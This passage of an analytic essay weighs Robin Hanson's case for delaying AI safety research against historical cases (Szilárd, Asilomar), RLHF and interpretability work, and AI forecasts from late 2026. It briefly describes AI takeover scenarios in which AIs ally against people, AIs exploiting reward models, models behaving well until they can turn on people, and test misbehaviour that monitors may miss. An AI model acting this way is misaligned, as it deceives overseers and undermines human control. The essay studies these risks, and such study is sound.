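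In 2019, Wei Dai posted a list of reasons for urgency in a world where many AI systems improve together. Dai doubted that people would keep their property once AIs were much more capable than they were. Making an AI share human values is also an extra requirement, and probably an expensive one, so the first human-level systems may not share them, and well-aligned systems may never catch up. AIs' share of the economy could grow slowly by AI standards but still leave people with little before they solved alignment. AIs might also learn to change what people believe and want, through propaganda or persuasive philosophy, so even people with secure property would need a trustworthy AI to protect them.

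A good reply to the point about cost was that nobody wants an AI they cannot control at all, so developers will have to solve that part of the problem to have anything to sell. Full agreement with human values is harder, and the market may not demand it. Hanson himself answered mainly that he didn't believe AGI was remotely close. He also discounted calls for more work from people who did that work for a living. Dai conceded at the time that he knew of no really good argument that AGI would arrive within a few decades.

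Byrnes argues that people could see a problem and still be unable to fix it in time. If AGI takes N years and the research to make it safe takes N + 5, people are in trouble however smoothly the N years go by. He imagines a decade or two of accidents that grow more serious despite the warning each one provides. After each accident, people propose remedies that fail, or that work but make the AI less useful. Some countries regulate, while others decide that a more capable AI would understand people better and so be safer.

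This is the same issue as Ord's serial depth. If more money and people can shorten the extra five years, the warning is enough, as Hanson believes; otherwise, someone has to start before it. Byrnes adds that starting early makes it easier to avoid a dangerous line of research altogether, because people can abandon an approach decades from success much more easily than one with working code on the internet.

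Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on the AI Impacts study, argued in 2022 that gradual change could end in an AI takeover. He was replying to *Linkpost*, a post inviting responses to Hanson's essay. Kokotajlo expected rival AIs to find it easier to ally against people than against one another. People might be useful allies at first, but as AIs gained power, any alliance would do better without them. The AIs might not even be rivals, since many could be copies of one model.

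Kokotajlo compared people's position to that of horses, but Hanson objected that horses are terrible at coordinating and never built humans to serve them.

Kokotajlo answered with a story about Atlantis, an island that Europeans discover in 1500 and whose people have ancient Greek technology. Cliffs make it impossible to invade, and its laws forbid its people to understand European ideas but let them use European goods. The Atlanteans invite Europeans in as servants, craftsmen and traders. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought it absurd to expect the Atlanteans to remain in charge just because the change was gradual and began on their terms.

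The Atlantis story shows why a warning might not help if alignment fails. The Atlanteans could most easily have changed course in the early years, when the arrangement was working well and they had nothing to complain about. The story cannot show that alignment will fail, because its premise is that the newcomers never become loyal to Atlantis.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Writing when GPT-3 and DALL-E were the AI systems in the news, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within 30 years and said he would be happy to bet on it. In 1983, impressive demonstrations had mistakenly persuaded him that human-level AI was near, and he left graduate school to spend nine years in AI research.

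In 2019 Hanson also offered to bet against Paul Christiano, who gave a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and 35% within 20. Hanson called these numbers crazy. Human labour is not obsolete, and little of the ten years is left, so Hanson may well win the ten-year bet, though that would not discredit a forecast of 15%.

Hanson's date of 2150 is much harder to defend. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as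 a major reason for the change. The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, which is still 110 years before Hanson's. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord puts the deadline for solving alignment at 2038 and cannot rule out that it will fall within nine months.

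Hanson would answer that excited people always give short dates. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the 18 months to October 2026, AI advanced faster than the public, AI experts and superforecasters expected. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it most. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were too optimistic. Things they predicted would happen within six months typically took six to 18 months.

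Hanson wrote mostly about cultural drift in September and October 2026, judging by his posts on *Overcoming Bias*. In the one post from those months with AI in its title, *Don't Other AIs*, he repeated his complaint that people too readily treat AIs as outsiders.

Hanson's claim that progress would be gradual and competitive has held up better than his predicted dates. In November 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). As a coding agent, it performed about as well as Anthropic's model at roughly half the cost. Another Google model had taken first place three weeks earlier. Foom would require one company to pull far ahead of the others, and none has. But Hanson pictured many suppliers, and the field is narrower than that. A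 commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* had expected this, noting that three to five products dominate most kinds of software, from search engines to databases.

There is also little sign so far that AI is suddenly speeding up its own development. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. The following month, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). Both statements can be true if AI's help has been only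 just enough to keep progress at its existing rate. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also sees AI as a normal technology so far, but says this kind of self-improvement could change that.

Smooth progress gives a long warning only if AGI is still far off. If AGI were known to be 14 years away, which is Erdil's median estimate, Hanson's 10% margin would be less than a year and a half either way. But nobody knows the timing that precisely. Patel and Erdil have seen the same steady progress, yet their estimates differ by about a decade, which is more than twice as long as Patel expects to wait for AGI.

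## What early safety work achieved, and what is still postponed

Hanson's case also depends on the claim that early research is badly aimed, because people usually need a concrete design before they can see what might go wrong with it. In 2015 Katja Grace tested this idea against historical cases for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She looked for earlier efforts with the features that make AI safety look unpromising, such as an unfamiliar danger, little feedback, few worried experts and a start at least 15 years ahead. She studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep nuclear weapons from Nazi Germany and the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering.

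### Szilárd and the chain reaction

In 1933 Szilárd, who had fled Germany, realised that if a neutron could make an atom release two more neutrons, the process would multiply and release enormous energy. He patented the idea in 1934, eleven years before the first atomic bomb, and asked the British government to keep the patent secret. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's findings, he may have wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, but the patent did neither. He also proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves.

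Leading British physicists thought Szilárd's proposed reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he had in mind. Uranium fission, the reaction that does work, was unknown until the end of 1938. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilárd had "the germ of a good idea" along with many wrong ones, and no experiments to support any of them. The technical part of his early work was therefore of almost no use later.

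Szilárd's preparation was more useful. When he heard about fission in January 1939, he saw at once that it might be the reaction he was looking for. By mid-March, he and other physicists at Columbia University had shown that fission releases neutrons. As Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilárd then revived his old plan for secrecy. American laboratories agreed to hold back their results, and prominent British physicists promised support.

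Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused, replying that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". A mistaken news story had led them to think that Americans had already published the key result. They also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which prompted official research programmes in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union.

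A second attempt at secrecy worked better. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Szilárd wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper at the suggestion, but a senior colleague persuaded him to agree. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, so they gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. MIRI is more cautious, because the German project fell far behind for other reasons too.

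This history partly supports Hanson. The secrets worth keeping were particular measurements that nobody could have identified in 1935. One person who had been thinking about the problem for five years was able to start a response within weeks, much as Hanson expects of a small group keeping watch. But the laboratories took longer to agree than to do the experiments, and one refusal defeated the plan. Starting early might not have solved this, since Szilárd did ask early and hardly anyone took him seriously.

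### Asilomar

Biologists reacted much faster to recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg had planned to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but stopped after another scientist objected. New methods soon made such experiments easy. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a pause on the most worrying ones, and scientists everywhere observed it. In February 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar replaced the pause with safety guidelines, which America's main funder of medical research made a condition of its grants.

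Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found no sign that anyone had prepared years ahead for the risks discussed there. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, knew of nobody who had predicted the new methods. He said the participants were too busy with existing experiments to spend much time on dangers five or more years away. They did have some recent practice from an earlier conference on the risks of tumour viruses.

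The response took under three years from Berg's experiment, with little or no earlier research on the problem, so it looks like a success for waiting. But it is weak evidence that the precautions would have worked, because the feared dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. The scientists had also developed bacteria meant not to survive outside a laboratory, and these proved hardier than expected. Grace notes that even good precautions may not be enough for an extreme danger. If a dangerous organism would otherwise escape about once a month, halving that rate helps a great deal when the organism causes stomach aches, but delays the disaster by only about a month when a single escape would destroy civilisation.

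Researchers from other fields had been entering molecular biology without knowing how to handle microbes, and the conference's lasting benefit was that it forced them to learn. Ord recommended early work of this kind, which is useful even if the predicted danger never appears.

### Learning from human preferences

By 2019 AI safety had a research record of its own. In *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, Byrnes listed problems on which he thought people could already make progress, and which would not solve themselves as AI advanced:

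- how to make AGI safe if it comes from methods like those of the day, or from algorithms like the human brain's
- what it would mean, precisely, for an AI to be limited to a task, to follow norms or to be interpretable
- whether to build agents with goals of their own, or systems that only help or answer questions
- what goals an AI should have, and what sort of world people should want afterwards

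He agreed with Hanson that there would be even more to do later. Of the research on these problems, the work on the methods of the day has had the clearest practical results so far. Companies began selling AI agents before anyone had settled whether agents were the right thing to build.

The best example of a practical result is learning from human preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train AI on tasks where people can recognise success but cannot easily specify it (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017). A programmer who writes a simple score for "clean the table" may get an AI that earns the score without cleaning the table. The paper cites this difficulty as a source of concern about misaligned AI.

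Their method had three parts that ran at the same time. An AI played an Atari game or controlled a simulated robot. A person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict those choices, and the AI trained to get a high score from it. If R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's total scores for two clips, the chance that a person prefers A is

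P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If two options have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and an option with a two-point lead has about an 88% chance. The researchers adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted the human choices as well as possible.

People had to judge less than 1% of what the AI did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which nobody had a good scoring formula. In the experiments, an AI could also exploit mistakes in the reward model, but collecting new human judgements during training helped to prevent this.

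None of the researchers had a modern chatbot to study. An MIT brief, *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023), notes that OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019, and that by 2023 it was part of ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's Claude. So Hanson was right that the useful work would involve concrete systems, but games and toy robots were close enough to the systems that eventually mattered.

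The work could probably have waited a few years, since a well-funded company with a good language model would have had strong commercial reasons to develop something similar. Training a model to imitate good conversations also achieves much of the same effect. But the 2017 method extended simpler experiments from earlier in the decade, and it took two more years to be applied to language models and about three more to appear in a popular product. A team that started in 2022 would have had to rush some of those steps.

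Some alignment researchers think the early start did harm by making AI more useful, which attracted investment. Others answer that companies would have found another way to make chatbots helpful, and that it's hard to study the method's deeper failures before the basic version works. Those failures matter because a reward model learns what people approve of, so training can favour a bad answer that people mistake for a good one. Early research solved much of the problem of making chatbots helpful, but less of the problem of controlling systems that people can't reliably judge.

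### Idealised agents

MIRI spent much of the 2010s on abstract questions, such as how a perfectly rational agent should reason about itself or about mathematics it has not had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes one of its best-known results, a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and today's language models do not use it. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI gave priority to policy and public communication because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

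In 2019 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that real AI would resemble the idealised systems in many classic arguments about AI risk. He explains in the *Alignment Newsletter* that these arguments assume a system with a goal in one part and a model of the world in another. The systems he saw looked more like a "grab bag of heuristics" that happened to earn high rewards. Hanson would have predicted this mismatch, because the early research was done without a concrete system to study.

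The abstract work was partly insurance, however, so it could have been worth doing even though products don't use it. MIRI expected trial and error to produce solutions that only appeared to work, and people would then need a theory to tell them from solutions that did work. The researcher Adam Gleave told AI Impacts there was about a 10% chance that the problem was roughly that hard. A small programme is easy to justify at those odds, even though it will most likely produce nothing that anyone uses.

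Interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a neural network, has had mixed results. Researchers began with image-recognition networks, before large language models existed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. His team had more success translating internal activity into text. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on its products, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

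### Crying wolf

Even well-aimed early work could do harm if it teaches the public to ignore the subject, as Hanson warned it might. In Shah's summary of the argument, AI safety has thousands of "fans" who confidently predict doom, however careful the researchers' own views are.

Byrnes replied that nearly everything he read on AI safety, from inside or outside the field, included the caveat that nobody knew when AGI would come. He admitted it was an open secret that many people working on the subject full-time thought it could well come within 10 or 20 years. His reply defends the researchers, but Hanson was complaining about what the public hears, which the researchers do not control.

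In 1939 the French discounted Szilárd's warning partly because of who had sent it, and Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible coming from Fermi or Niels Bohr. By contrast, the scientists at Asilomar warned of dangers that never appeared, yet Grace reports Berg's view that their openness earned them a good deal of public trust. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) says that people still hold the conference up as a model fifty years later, less for its particular rules than for the way scientists governed themselves. People seem to forgive a false alarm when it concerns specific experiments and those who raised it relax the rules as they learn more. A general, undated prediction of catastrophe is harder to withdraw because no single result refutes it.

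### Whether developers would fix it

AI Impacts interviewed Hanson, Paul Christiano, Shah and Gleave, researchers who all thought AI would probably turn out safe by default. Shah found that all four doubted AI would advance in sudden jumps, expected the safety problem to be easier once powerful systems existed, and thought ordinary AI researchers would try to solve it when they saw evidence of it.

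Shah reasoned that nobody wants to build an AI that works against them. He put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe at about 90% even without extra effort from people who worry about the long-term future. If AI advanced suddenly, he thought a catastrophe was about 70% likely, though he was much less sure of that number. Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut this to 5%.

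None of this amounts to advice to wait. Christiano was optimistic about the default outcome but still thought safety work could halve the loss. Shah agreed with almost all of Hanson's argument but continued to work on alignment. He thought he and the pessimists probably disagreed about whether developers would solve the underlying problem or apply a patch that fails on more capable systems.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models that misbehaved in a test made of fictional dilemmas. Training a model on similar dilemmas improved its score on the test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, reduced its misbehaviour in the test to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped, as did training on stories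 about AIs that behave well.

Developers had seen a problem, tried several remedies and found some that carried over to new situations, much as Shah hoped. This work also required a model that could misbehave in the relevant way, so nobody could have done it in 2015. But the result may not be typical. Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 note that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

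In October 2026, METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a less encouraging assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

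That is a problem for anyone who expects developers to fix flaws as they appear. Limited capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, so the fixes have to improve at least as fast as the models do. In 2019, Christiano said he would worry more if an AI behaved well until it had a chance to turn on people and then did so, without causing a catastrophe. If METR is right about the detection methods, developers could miss the signs that would come before such an event.

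### Leaving the work to AI

People who want to postpone safety research can now argue, as Hanson did not in 2022, that future AI systems may be able to do the research themselves. Shah proposed a version of this in 2019, in which people would align systems perhaps ten times as intelligent as themselves and let those systems work out how to align much stronger ones.

The argument for leaving safety research to future AI resembles Hanson's argument about savings, but with a far higher return. If AI can do a year of a person's research in a day, a year of human work now adds very little to the eventual total. The AI could also experiment on the real systems. A donor who believes this should perhaps save for computing time instead of funding the training of researchers.

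The main difficulty with postponing safety work is that people would be relying on AI to solve the problem that makes AI hard to rely on. Suppose AI systems will do the equivalent of 1,000 years of alignment research, but people can recognise and use only half of it. A better way to check results that raised the usable share to 55% would add 50 years of usable research. If a few people could develop that method in two years, they should start now. By the same calculation, work that duplicates what the AI will do has almost no value, so the argument for postponing is strong for that work but weak for research on trust and checking.

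AI that is good enough to do alignment research will probably also be good enough to speed up AI development, and companies will have to decide how much of it to use for each. The plan also depends on building more capable systems first, but according to METR's review, current systems are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers the same choice for a wider set of problems. It describes a scenario in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years, and asks how people should handle new weapons, AI-backed dictatorships, claims to resources in space and digital minds that might deserve moral consideration. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people cannot always leave these problems to future AI, because some will require decisions before AI is able to help,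 and some decisions will be hard to reverse. Technical problems can usually wait for more capable AI, but advice on how to prevent a small group from taking power comes too late if the group has already taken it.

### When governments should act

Governments also have to decide whether to wait. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by an expert panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks and how to reduce them accumulates slowly. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

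The best argument for waiting is that bad rules tend to last. If legislators write detailed requirements for today's models, developers may move on to something else after companies and regulators have built their procedures around those rules. Hanson makes the same point by comparing AI with nuclear power.

The genetic guidelines show that acting early need not have this effect. They were strict at first, when there was very little evidence, and officials revised them nearly 30 times as the evidence improved. Today they place few limits on ordinary experiments. But they were conditions on research grants, which officials could change more easily than a law, and scientists designed them partly to avoid legislation.

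Grace also documents a weakness in this kind of self-government. Several participants noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe while worrying about other people's. An AI company could easily make the same mistake when judging the risk of its own models. Outsiders may be unable to correct it, since much of the evidence is inside the company. Examples that Anthropic left out of its public risk report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

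The strongest reason for governments to act before the evidence is firm, at least by requiring companies to report incidents and admit independent testers, is that without such rules legislators may not get the evidence they are waiting for. A reporting rule is also fairly easy to repeal if the danger proves small, whereas a ban on a type of model could do a lot of harm even if it lasted only a few years.

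Delay also changes who has a stake in the outcome. Berg believed that Congress lost interest in banning recombinant DNA research once people saw that it could make money, and he advised scientists to reach an understanding with the public before commercial interests become involved. Commercial interests have been involved in AI for a long time, which may make a ban harder to pass, but companies can still work carefully. Biotechnology companies were free to ignore the Asilomar guidelines, yet they followed them more rigorously than most universities did.
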